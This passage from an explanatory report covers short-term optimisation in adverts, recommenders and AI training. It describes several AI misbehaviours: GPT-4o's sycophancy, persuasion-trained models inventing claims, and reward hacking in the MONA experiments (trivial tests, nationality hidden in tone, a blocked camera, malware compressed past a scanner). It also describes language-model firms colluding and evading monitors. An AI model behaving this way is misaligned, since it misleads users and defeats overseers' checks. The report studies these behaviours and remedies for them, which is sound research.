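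As a result, in 2011 Google altered the auction that decides which adverts appear, giving more weight to whether users are satisfied after they click. It also cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for users and the business, though they give no revenue figures. In the accompanying conference paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), they suggest that other websites could also show fewer adverts at no long-run cost, or even at a profit.

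### Twenty-one months of adverts on Pandora

The largest published experiment of this kind was at Pandora, an American internet radio service that plays adverts between songs. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses data on almost 35 million listeners from June 2014 to April 2016. Pandora randomly assigned listeners to groups that heard three, four or six advert breaks an hour, with an average of one, one and a half or two adverts per break, and kept them in the same groups throughout.

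Listeners heard fewer adverts than scheduled, partly because Pandora could not always sell the slots. The table shows the two extreme groups and the control group, which kept Pandora's usual schedule. The last column is adverts per hour multiplied by listening time.

| Group | Adverts per hour | Listening time in the last month | Adverts heard in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewest adverts | 2.7 | 101.8 | 77 |
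| Usual schedule | 3.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Most adverts | 5.0 | 97.1 | 134 |

Each additional advert per hour reduced listening by about 2.1%. The effect built up slowly and levelled off only after 12 to 15 months. 10% more adverts cut listening by about 0.2% in the first month and about 0.7% by the end, so a one-month test would have missed about two thirds of the loss. Most of the loss came from people who listened on fewer days or stopped altogether, and only about 18% came from people listening less on the days they tuned in.

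Although the long-run loss was three times the short-run one, a short test might have led to the same decision. The group with the most adverts still heard 34% more of them in total than the control group, as the table shows, and a one-month test would have predicted about 37% more. If every advert earned the same, more adverts would look profitable either way. The calculation is rough, because listening time includes ad-free listening by subscribers, and advertisers might pay less per advert when there are more of them. Goli and colleagues could not settle the question because their agreement with Pandora ruled out a full cost-benefit analysis.

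The line also can't be extended far. Extrapolating a loss of 2.1% per advert would put the most profitable number at about 26 an hour, but no group heard more than about five on average. A program that used the formula to set the number that high would risk an extremal failure like that of the shop with the delivery fee of 30.

Adverts also helped Pandora's income by leading some listeners to pay for an ad-free subscription. Each additional advert per hour raised the share of listeners who had one at the end of the experiment by 0.14 percentage points, but lowered the share who listened at all in its final month by 0.34 points. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later experiment with more than seven million Pandora users over 18 months. The effect on subscriptions levelled off in under six months, while the effect on listening again took over a year.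 A six-month test would therefore have counted nearly all the new subscribers but missed some of the lost listening.

Learning from ordinary records instead of an experiment would have led to a different mistake. When Goli and colleagues estimated the effect of adverts from changes in the control group's own listening, they found a loss of 6.6% per advert, compared with 2.3% in the experiment for comparable listeners. Pandora limits how often a person hears the same advert, so people who listen for many hours run out of adverts. Long listening therefore leads to fewer adverts, but in the records it looks as if fewer adverts lead to longer listening. A learning agent trained on such records would show too few adverts to maximise the owner's profit, and so would collect too little revenue today.

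More advertising doesn't always drive people away, either. Goli and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sahni and Zhang in which more prominent advertising increased use of a search engine, perhaps because some adverts were what people were looking for.

Reiley (2018) did not enter the Pandora trial in a public registry until two years after it ended, so the team could have seen the results before choosing which outcomes to emphasize. Such selective emphasis is unlikely to explain the main result, which is about 18 times its standard error.

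### Ranking systems and lasting satisfaction

Clicks and listening time only measure how much people use a service. It is harder to find out whether they are glad, months later, that they used it, and recent research on ranking systems has made only modest progress on this.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment on a large short-video platform that wanted its users to sleep more. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking of short clips in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. A random group of users could receive these clips. During the campaign week, their late-night use rose by 14.75% and their total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for several weeks after the platform removed the boost.

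The researchers argue that many of these users liked celebrity videos, but the ranking system had rarely shown them any and so had little evidence that they did. The campaign supplied that evidence, the system recommended more videos of the same kind, and people stayed up watching. This is the hot stove effect in reverse, since an accident made the system try an option it had underrated. Random assignment provides good evidence that the campaign raised use but weaker evidence for this explanation, although the platform's logs do show feeds shifting towards related videos.

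The campaign failed to reduce late-night viewing, which was its aim. It did correct a mistake by the ranking system's own measure, and Luo and colleagues describe it as an improvement in matching videos to viewers. The experiment measured use, not satisfaction, so it doesn't show whether viewers were happier with their evenings or just more tired. It does show how an adaptive system can undo an attempt to protect users when the system's reward stays the same.

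Some platforms now ask viewers directly whether they are satisfied. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) trains a ranking system on answers to the question "Are you satisfied with this video?", because behaviour alone doesn't reveal how satisfied a viewer is. Very few viewers answer, which makes training difficult. The question is also only about the video that has just played, so someone could truthfully answer yes after every video and still regret the total time spent watching.

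Longer-term surveys also get few responses. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) describes POPROX, a research platform that sends news to volunteers over long periods and surveys them weekly. Few volunteers filled in the surveys. The paper found little or no published research on how users' experience of a recommender changes over time, or on how long a change to the recommender takes to have its full effect. With so little research, nobody can yet say how often a ranking system that raises engagement lowers lasting satisfaction.

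### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI started to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this addition and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

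A small change in the weights of a reward can be enough to make training favour flattery. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 with users, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If users' approval makes up a fifth of the reward, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 7.4 to 6.6. If it makes up two fifths, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8. Training then favours the flattering answer in every conversation of this kind, although most of the weight is still on the better signal.

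OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard tests gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. It has since called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results are good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing.

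In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The admission is unusually direct, but the update was in use for only a few days, and neither statement compares how satisfied its users were at first and later.

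A *New York Times* investigation suggests that the short-term explanation is incomplete. The Decoder's summary of it, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become ChatGPT's main measures of success. A version called "HH" won the A/B tests because people who used it came back more often. Microsoft had chosen a similar measure for Bing as a sign of satisfied users. People return to a search engine mostly because it finds things, but they may return to a chatbot because it agrees with them. If so, tracking return rates for a year instead of a week would still have favoured flattery.

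The harm may also have been more serious than annoyance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails as early as March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. Their investigation found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from a list of cases how many of these crises a less agreeable chatbot would have prevented.

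### Models trained to win customers and votes

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the new reward. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran a cleaner test on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians, and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version. In a second method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of each version.

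The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on new items, and GPT-4o checked the texts for deception. Every model had instructions to stay truthful. These are the results for text feedback.

| Task and model | Contests won by the trained model | Deceptive texts before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
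| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. In a post about a bombing, it gave 80 deaths where the article reported at least 78. It also used more populist language and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often.

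The paper's summary makes the pattern look stronger than it is. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced that sales gain raised deception by 5.7%. For elections, the summary combines one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing was from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches. With 1,024 products in the test, that is about three more deceptive pitches, which could easily be chance.

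Qwen's social media posts are much better evidence, since the number containing disinformation rose from about 17 in 1,024 to 49. But on the same task, Llama's posts became more popular while about 23 fewer contained disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches hardly sold better after training, yet they contained more false claims. Training on approval clearly can produce deception, and did in most of El and Zou's comparisons, but the amount of deception doesn't simply rise with success.

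The gain in persuasion also appeared with human readers. When El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, the people preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases. But they only said which description made them more likely to buy. Nobody received a product and returned it because the description was false. The models were rewarded only for the customer's choice, so they couldn't learn that a false claim might drive customers away, and the experiment can't show whether it would.

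### Forecasters with cheap data about next month

Easy access to short-term information can make people focus on the short term, even when nobody rewards them for it. *Does Alternative Data Improve Financial Forecasting?* (Dessaint, Foucault and Fresard, 2024) studies analysts who forecast companies' results. Alternative data comes from outside the usual accounts and announcements, such as card payments or satellite pictures of car parks, and mostly helps to predict the near future. As it became available, the analysts' short-term forecasts became more informative and their long-term forecasts less so.

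In their 2020 working paper, the same researchers explain that the new data make short-term information easier to obtain. If forecasting next quarter and forecasting the next five years are separate tasks, an analyst with limited time puts less effort into the second. Unlike Holmstrom and Milgrom's workers, who neglect an unmeasured task because the bonus is for another one, these analysts neglect long-term forecasts because short-term forecasting has become easier. In the researchers' model, this is the best use of the analysts' time, but investors who depend on long-term forecasts may still be worse off.

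### The cases that companies publish

Companies produced or partly controlled much of this evidence. Employees of Microsoft and Google wrote about their own products, Pandora limited what the researchers could discuss, and OpenAI published its explanation after a public backlash.

This probably makes companies look more careful than they are. Suppose 100 websites show too many adverts and 20 of them run a year-long test. Fifteen of those cut their adverts, and ten publish the result. Readers then see ten mistakes, all corrected, while 85 websites still show too many adverts. Eighty of these never ran a long test, so their owners have nothing to report, and the owners of the other five have good reason not to reveal that they found a problem and ignored it.

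Published examples can also make conflicts between the short and the long run look more common than they are. The fault in Bing was interesting enough for a paper because revenue rose as the search results got worse. A test in which a better page earned more both in the first week and a year later would be less likely to be published. This bias affects Google's ten changes less because the team reported them together, though it also chose which changes to study.

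Fast, obvious failures are also easier to catch. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days. But Pandora's heaviest advertising reduced listening by less than 3% over 21 months, a loss no manager would have spotted without a control group.

The GPT-4o case is the only one here with both a company's account and an outside investigation, and the two conflict. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. According to The Decoder's summary, the team responsible for the model's tone found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it.

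## Can an agent's objective or training be changed so that it values the long run?

Microsoft, Google and OpenAI corrected their short-sighted systems by hand, choosing a better measure or rewriting their release rules. Researchers have also tried to make the agent itself value the long run by changing its reward, training or instructions. These remedies address different causes, and the wrong one can have no effect or even do harm. For example, a higher discount factor does not help a website whose tests end before any users leave, and it may help two pricing programs collude.

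| Remedy | Cause it treats | What the designer needs to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise γ, or maximise average reward | Discounting | Little in advance, but the agent needs more data |
| Reward a prediction of the long-run outcome | Short-term proxy | Which early signs lead to that outcome |
| Forbid certain actions | Any cause, if the harmful actions are known | Where the safe limit lies |
| Penalise departures from known behaviour | A proxy that fails in unfamiliar territory | That the known behaviour was good |
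| Describe future consequences in the prompt | A language model's planning errors | What the consequences are |
| Train on one step at a time, with an overseer's approval | Gaming a reward over several steps | Which actions are good for the long run |

### Longer horizons and average reward

Raising γ makes learning harder because an agent's estimates grow with its horizon, while the differences between its options stay about the same size. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that moves around a loop of three states, A, B and C, and earns a reward of 3 each time it goes from A to B.

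| γ | Value of being at A | Value of being at B | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 6.15 | 3.93 | 2.22 |
| 0.9 | 11.07 | 8.97 | 2.10 |
| 0.99 | 101.01 | 98.99 | 2.02 |

At γ = 0.8, an agent would have to misjudge the value of A by 36% to confuse it with B, but at γ = 0.99 an error of 2% is enough.

Naik and colleagues subtract a running average of past rewards from each new reward. The average here is 1, so at γ = 0.99 the values shrink to 1.01 and −1.01, and the agent can focus on learning the difference between them. In a queueing task, Q-learning with this correction did not get worse as γ approached 1. The correction works less well when the agent's behaviour during training differs a lot from the policy it is learning, because the running average is then wrong for that policy.

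A designer can also drop γ and maximise the average reward per step:

ρ = limit of (r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{N−1})/N as N grows

A seller that cheats once for 10 and then earns nothing has a long-run average reward of 0, while an honest one has an average of 6. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*, point out that researchers usually judge agents by their total or average reward, even when they train them on a discounted sum. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) says that a discounted agent will, in theory, find a policy with the best average reward once the discount factor γ is close enough to 1. But *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) notes that most discounted methods become unstable in practice as γ approaches 1.

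Average reward is attractive for agents that act often, because discounting at every step compounds quickly. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* calculates that a program with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per half-hour has a yearly discount factor of about 10⁻⁷⁷, which no owner would choose.

But maximizing average reward may favor the long run too much. It gives no weight to a one-off gain, however large, because any fixed sum averaged over endless steps is zero. With this objective, the fishery's owner would keep 500 fish even if selling them and investing the money would pay far more.

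Adamczyk and colleagues' theory also assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other. This assumption fails when a customer leaves for good or a fish stock dies out, so the theory's guarantees don't cover irreversible losses, where looking ahead matters most.

### Rewarding a prediction

When the reward leaves out late outcomes, a designer can try to predict them. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine a short experiment with older records. The records show how the long-run outcome Y depended on early signs S and on characteristics X that people had beforehand. The index is the expected outcome given both:

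surrogate index = E[Y | S, X]

The predicted long-run effect of a change is the average index among people who received it minus the average among those who did not.

Suppose a shop tries higher prices for a month. Profit per customer rises by 2, but return visits fall by 0.5. In the shop's records, each extra 1 of first-month profit goes with 3 more profit over the year, and each extra visit goes with 15 more. The predicted effect on yearly profit is

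3 × 2 − 15 × 0.5 = −1.5

An agent rewarded for first-month profit would raise prices, but one rewarded by the index would not.

The prediction is right only if the change affects the long-run outcome entirely through the early signs. If the higher prices also drive some customers to a rival next winter, at a cost of 4 per customer that neither sign reflects, the true effect is −5.5. The short experiment ends too soon to reveal this error.

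The early signs must also predict the outcome in the new experiment as they did in the records. The records can mislead if a hidden cause affects both the early signs and the outcome, a problem that *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) tries to correct. For example, people with a lot of free time may visit a site often this week and still use it next year. A notification can bring in a busy person without giving them more free time, so an index based on the records would overstate the extra visit's effect on later use. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that engagement can rise in such cases while long-term retention falls.

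Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-run results from the Riverside site and predicted them using records from three other sites. Six quarters of data on jobs, earnings and benefits gave an estimate close to the programme's actual effect on employment over nine years.

### What online platforms have found

The index has also done fairly well in business. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) checked a simple version at Netflix. Its conclusions after 14 days agreed with the results measured after 63 days about 95% of the time, but it missed at least a fifth of the changes that the 63-day results would have led Netflix to launch. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares ways of choosing which customers to target. Choosing by revenue over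 the first one to six months did not detectably beat the firm's existing practice, while the index's estimates soon matched those based on 18 months of revenue.

A firm may be able to judge a change's long-run effect from its short-run effect, without a more elaborate method. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that changes rarely have opposite effects in the short and long run. They also found it hard to predict the long-run effect on a metric better than the short-run effect on the same metric does. They expected reversals mainly with changes to content quality, with prices, and with games that push players hard to spend.

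Facebook removed several quality measures from its ranking system for a random group of users. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in a comparison group after three months.

The workshop's view is reassuring about the changes that employees usually propose, though Sigerson and colleagues concede that systematic public evidence is scarce. It is less reassuring about learning agents, which search for whatever raises their score and so may find the exceptions more often than employees do. One participant described how people can do the same. If engagement after seven days has predicted engagement after 60 days in past experiments, a team can send everyone a notification every seven days, which raises the seven-day figure but stops it from predicting the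 60-day one.

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has built early signs of later use into its ranking systems. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour that preceded a lasting return by occasional users, who had been active on at most one day a week. About 4% of them moved to at least three days a week for the next two weeks. Users who clicked more seemed more likely to make this change, but those who clicked more per item shown than they usually did were less likely to. Saving images and exploring related ones in depth remained good signs.

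Pinterest's new reward adds up the saves and similar actions that follow within a session, giving less weight to those that come later. Pinterest also counts it as a bad sign when a user closes an image within a second. Wang and colleagues report that engagement and retention improved in A/B tests, and Pinterest now uses the method in its home feed, related images, search and notifications.

The A/B tests are better evidence than the screening, which relied on correlations and was only moderately good at predicting who would return. But the "long term" in the screening was two weeks, and the goal was use of the service. As ChatGPT's return rates showed, people may come back to a product that is bad for them. An index also goes out of date as products and users change, so *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) recommends retraining it on current outcomes whenever possible.

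### Limits and penalties

A hard constraint removes some actions from the agent's choices, whatever their reward. The impatient fishery owner with γ = 0.90 would sell all 1,000 fish when fishing costs nothing. If a rule requires that 500 remain, the owner sells 500 and then catches 25 a year, so the fish survive even though the owner is as impatient as before.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that manages a data centre and can act freely only within a safe range. They note that this approach suits settings where designers know which actions are dangerous. A rule that at least 500 fish must be left in the water, for example, fails if disease means that the stock now needs 700 to recover.

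Software outside the agent has to enforce the limit. When their targets rose, the agents managing portfolios and setting wages in Ling and colleagues' experiment broke limits they had been given.

A penalty for moving away from known behaviour is softer. If the known policy chooses an action with probability π₀ and the new one chooses it with probability π, Adamczyk and colleagues replace the reward r with

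r − (1/β) log(π/π₀)

where a small β means a strong penalty. Suppose a shop's old program overcharged 1% of customers, and overcharging brings in 1 more per sale. If each sale is a separate choice, the best new policy at β = 1 overcharges 2.7% of customers. At β = 10 it overcharges 99.6%. The penalty can therefore keep an agent close to behaviour that people have already checked, but it doesn't make the agent care about what happens next year. It also preserves bad habits, because a program that starts from a record of overcharging pays a penalty for becoming honest.

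### Telling a language model what will happen

The easiest remedy for language-model agents is to describe the future consequences in the prompt. Such a prompt helped groups in GovSim, the fishing test, last about four months longer, but it also included the sustainable limit.

A warning without a number seems less effective, since the households in the energy experiment received such a warning and still overdrew their reserve. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so a better test would run the same game with the warning alone, with the limit alone and with both.

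Even an agent that understands the consequences may ignore them, as GPT-4o-mini did when it was king in Borah's game. If an agent shares a lake and expects the others to take the fish anyway, a warning that the stock will soon collapse gives it a reason to catch more now.

### The case for short-sighted agents

Some safety researchers want agents to look less far ahead, because an agent that plans over many steps can find ways to earn a high reward that its designers would not want. This is called reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind imagine an agent that is trained to make profits and discovers that it can send malicious software by email. A scanner catches the software. If the designers then train the agent against the scanner, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

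Their method, MONA, stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary training maximises the reward now plus the expected value of later rewards. MONA maximises

immediate reward + overseer's approval

for one step at a time. The approval is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later on. In the seller example, cheating brings in 10 now and honesty 6. An overseer who gives honesty an approval of 5 and cheating none makes honesty the better choice, although its true later value is 54 at γ = 0.9. The approval can be far from accurate as long as it favours the right action by enough.

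The agent gains nothing now from preparing a trick that pays off later. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training, using the same rewards for both, in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. With MONA it earned a lower measured reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.
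- A language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text. The data made nationality a perfect guide to the right answer, while cash flow was right only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA it did about as well as it could without using nationality.
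- In a simple grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera and push in two.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined the released data from a version of the grid world with a neural-network agent. In those data, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time, and MONA never did. These are strong results, but all three settings were designed so that the cheating took more than one step. MONA doesn't stop single-step cheating, such as an answer that flatters the user.

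MONA also limits how good an agent can become. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, that looked like a blunder to top players but proved brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised in January 2025 against using MONA on the systems of the time, which they considered weak enough to monitor in other ways, and presented it as preparation for much stronger ones. Models have become far more capable since then.

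Good approval is hard to supply in practice. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, while the original work used about a million, so it may have had too little training to learn either the task or how to cheat.

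MONA also conflicts with the surrogate index. The index rewards an agent for the early results of its actions, whereas MONA's overseer must judge an action without seeing its results. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on what a second, fixed model did with the rewritten loan application, the agent again learned to pass the applicant's nationality to that model. Using an index gives a firm better information about what customers do, but it also gives the agent a reason to manipulate the early results that the index measures.

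Short-sighted training could have a second benefit in markets, because it removes the incentive for the kinds of collusion and price manipulation that depend on planning ahead. That incentive would return if an overseer approved of such plans.

### What counts as a myopic agent?

An agent trained on immediate reward may still plan ahead. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models learn to predict one fragment of text at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs.

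*Open Problems with Myopia* explores the difference with a button that gives an agent 1 now and takes 10 from it in the next episode. A myopic agent should press it. The authors want agents that do so reliably, because an agent that gives up reward now for more later might also behave well in training only to be deployed. They describe several ways in which an agent that cares only about the present might still refrain:

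- It may reason that its predecessor was almost identical and made the same choice. If it refrains, it can expect that its predecessor refrained too, which saves it 10 at a cost of 1.
- It may not know what time it is. If the button instead takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000, an agent that sees more than a 10% chance of being past that step will refrain.
- Its goal may simply be not to press the button. Some short-sighted goal fits any sequence of actions, so knowing that an agent is myopic never proves that it is safe.

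A commenter on the post replies that common training methods favour agents that press the button, because these agents earn more in each episode, but that selection among whole agents might undo this. For example, a firm might train 100 pricing programs on each day's profit and replace the worst half every month with copies of the best. The monthly selection would favour programs whose prices bring customers back the next week, which the daily training does not reward.

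### Costs that a longer horizon leaves out

Suppose a trading program has a large holding to sell each week. It can sell everything on Monday for a profit of 100, but this lowers the price and other holders lose 150. Or it can sell gradually for a profit of 90, and other holders lose 20. Neither choice affects the program's later profits.

The program sells on Monday at any discount factor γ. Maximizing average reward leads to the same choice, because the Monday sale earns 100 a week and the gradual sale earns 90. Using a surrogate index that predicts the trader's yearly profit also leads to the Monday sale. A prompt that describes the losses of other holders doesn't change which sale earns more, though it might influence a language model that gives some weight to other people. MONA's overseer would favour the gradual sale only if it cared about the other holders.

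Subtracting their losses from the reward makes the Monday sale worth −50 and the gradual sale worth 70, so even a completely myopic program sells gradually. A hard limit on daily sales would also make it sell gradually. Either change costs the program's owner 10 a week.

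## Which market rules make restraint pay?

Few owners of a trading program would give up 10 a week to spare other holders a larger loss, but a market rule can make restraint the more profitable choice. The classic proposal is a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, which charges people for the damage their decisions do to others.

### A charge for the eleventh tonne

In GovSim, five boats share a lake where the remaining fish double each month, up to 100 tonnes, so each boat can take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If one boat takes an eleventh tonne, the lake refills only to 98, and the boats must catch 48 tonnes the next month instead of 50 to let it recover. If they share this loss equally, the boat that took the extra tonne loses 0.4 tonnes and the other four lose 1.6 between them.

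At a price of 1 per tonne and γ = 0.95, the extra tonne earns the boat 1 now and reduces its income next month by an amount worth 0.38 today. The right charge for the tonne is 1.52, today's value of the loss to the other boats. With this charge, the boat loses a net 0.90 by taking the tonne, the same as the fleet as a whole.

This charge corrects the externality but not impatience. With only two boats, an extra tonne caught now reduces each boat's catch next month by one tonne, and the charge is 0.95. A boat with γ = 0.95 would have a net loss of 0.90 from taking the extra tonne, but a completely myopic boat ignores its own later loss and still gains 0.05. To deter the myopic boat, the charge would also have to cover that boat's own later loss.

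Whoever collects the charge has to know each boat's catch and how fast the fish breed. An agent could learn to avoid the charge by landing fish where nobody weighs them or by switching to an exempt species.

*AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets* (Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) points out that putting a money value on such damage can be impractical. In the paper's model, even a single owner of the whole fishery usually has no simple formula for the best plan, because the value of a fish left in the water depends on every later decision.

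### A learning agent that sets the prices

Danassis and colleagues therefore trained a "policymaker" to set prices by trial and error. In their simulation, eight learning harvesters fish four stocks and sell to eight classes of buyers. The harvesters see only past prices, their own efforts and their own income. The policymaker sees the stocks, everyone's effort, the buyers' budgets and roughly how much the buyers value each fish. Its reward combines the harvesters' income, the buyers' welfare, fairness and the condition of the most depleted stock.

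The researchers compared its prices with market prices, at which buyers spend their whole budget and the entire catch sells. The shortfall in the table is how far the most depleted stock was below its natural level. The welfare figures are for the more plentiful fishery.

| Prices | Shortfall, plentiful fish | Harvesters' welfare | Buyers' welfare | Shortfall, scarce fish | Scarce-fish games in which a stock ran out |
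| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market | 34% | – | – | 97.3% | 9.8% |
| Policymaker, all four aims | 28.7% | −7.4% | −7.0% | 82.1% | 4.6% |
| Policymaker, fish stocks only | 26% | −31.4% | +1.2% | 63.3% | 2.2% |

When fish were scarce, the policymaker that aimed only to protect stocks kept the worst-off stock at about 37% of its natural level, compared with under 3% at market prices. The gain was modest when fish were plentiful. The policymaker with four aims also left about 15% of the catch unsold.

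Its prices differed from market prices by 170% to 437% on average, depending on the fish. When the researchers penalised it for departing from market prices, the difference fell to between 17% and 20%, but the shortfall rose to 33.6%, almost the same as in the market. They suggest that small adjustments may be more realistic to adopt, although in this test such adjustments did almost nothing for the fish.

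A government could enforce such prices by taxing or subsidising the difference from the market price, or by buying and selling reserves. The harvesters learned alongside the policymaker, so the results include some adaptation, but the harvesters could change only how hard they fished, and the buyers didn't learn. The policymaker coped well with random errors in the buyers' valuations, but real buyers might understate what they would pay to get a lower price.

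### Taking turns by the calendar

A much simpler rule leaves prices alone and shows every agent the same repeating signal. In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) trained up to 64 agents to fish a shared stock. Each agent observed only its own past actions and rewards. In one version, all of them also saw a number from a repeating sequence that was unrelated to the fish stock.

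Such a signal helps because independent agents can't otherwise coordinate. If two boats each go out on a random half of the days, both go out on a quarter of days and neither does on another quarter. With a calendar, one can learn to fish on odd dates and the other on even dates, or both can learn to stop fishing for a while.

The signal raised the agents' total welfare by 258% on average and let them fish sustainably in a 46% wider range of conditions. The largest welfare gain was 3,306%, so much of the average may come from a few cases in which agents earned almost nothing without the signal.

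Nobody has to observe the stock or enforce anything, which makes the rule easy to run but also fragile. A boat that started fishing every day would take some of the others' catch without penalty. Lee, Bu and colleagues warn in their position paper *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) that turn-taking may also break down in large groups if agents learn to get in first by flooding the communication channel. Agents could do this on a platform that hands out turns on request, but not where a calendar sets the turns.

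### Fines work better than a written ban

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), which shares some researchers with the energy-reserve experiment, tests penalties for language models. Two firms repeatedly decide how much to make of two products. Prices fall as total output rises, so the firms can collude by dividing the market, with each making mostly one product and facing little competition for it.

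In one condition no rule prohibited this, and in another the firms' prompts banned it. In the third, a program monitored outputs and market shares and could penalise firms, first with a warning, then with a fine of 35%, 75% or 100% of the firm's profit for the round (at least $200), and as a last resort with suspension. Firms could earn back good standing. The researchers ran each condition 90 times, using three models in six pairings.

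| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The enforced rule reduced collusion in all six pairings. The written ban made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. The portfolio managers in Ling and colleagues' experiment also broke written limits.

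Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a simple condition for deterrence:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the extra profit from colluding for a round, p is the chance that the monitor catches and penalises the firm, and S is the discounted cost of the penalty. If collusion brings in an extra 100 and the chance of a penalty is one half, the penalty must cost the firm at least 200. It must also come quickly, because for a firm with γ = 0.9, a fine that arrives ten rounds later has to be about 570 to have the same effect.

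The threat of penalties alone wasn't enough in the experiment, and the program imposed 427 fines, nearly five per run, and 12 suspensions. It also sent each firm a notice every round with its current status and advice on how to recover, while the written ban never changed. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the notices, and a condition with notices but no fines would show how much.

The firms may also have found other ways to collude. The collusion score measures only how they divided the two products, so two firms that equally restricted their output of both would raise prices and still look competitive. The monitor might detect this, because one of its signals flags outputs that stay too similar. Total profit was only 16% lower than in the condition without a rule, while severe collusion fell far more. The researchers warn that firms could learn to stay just below fixed thresholds,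 an example of Goodhart's law.

### Contracts, mediators and repeated dealings

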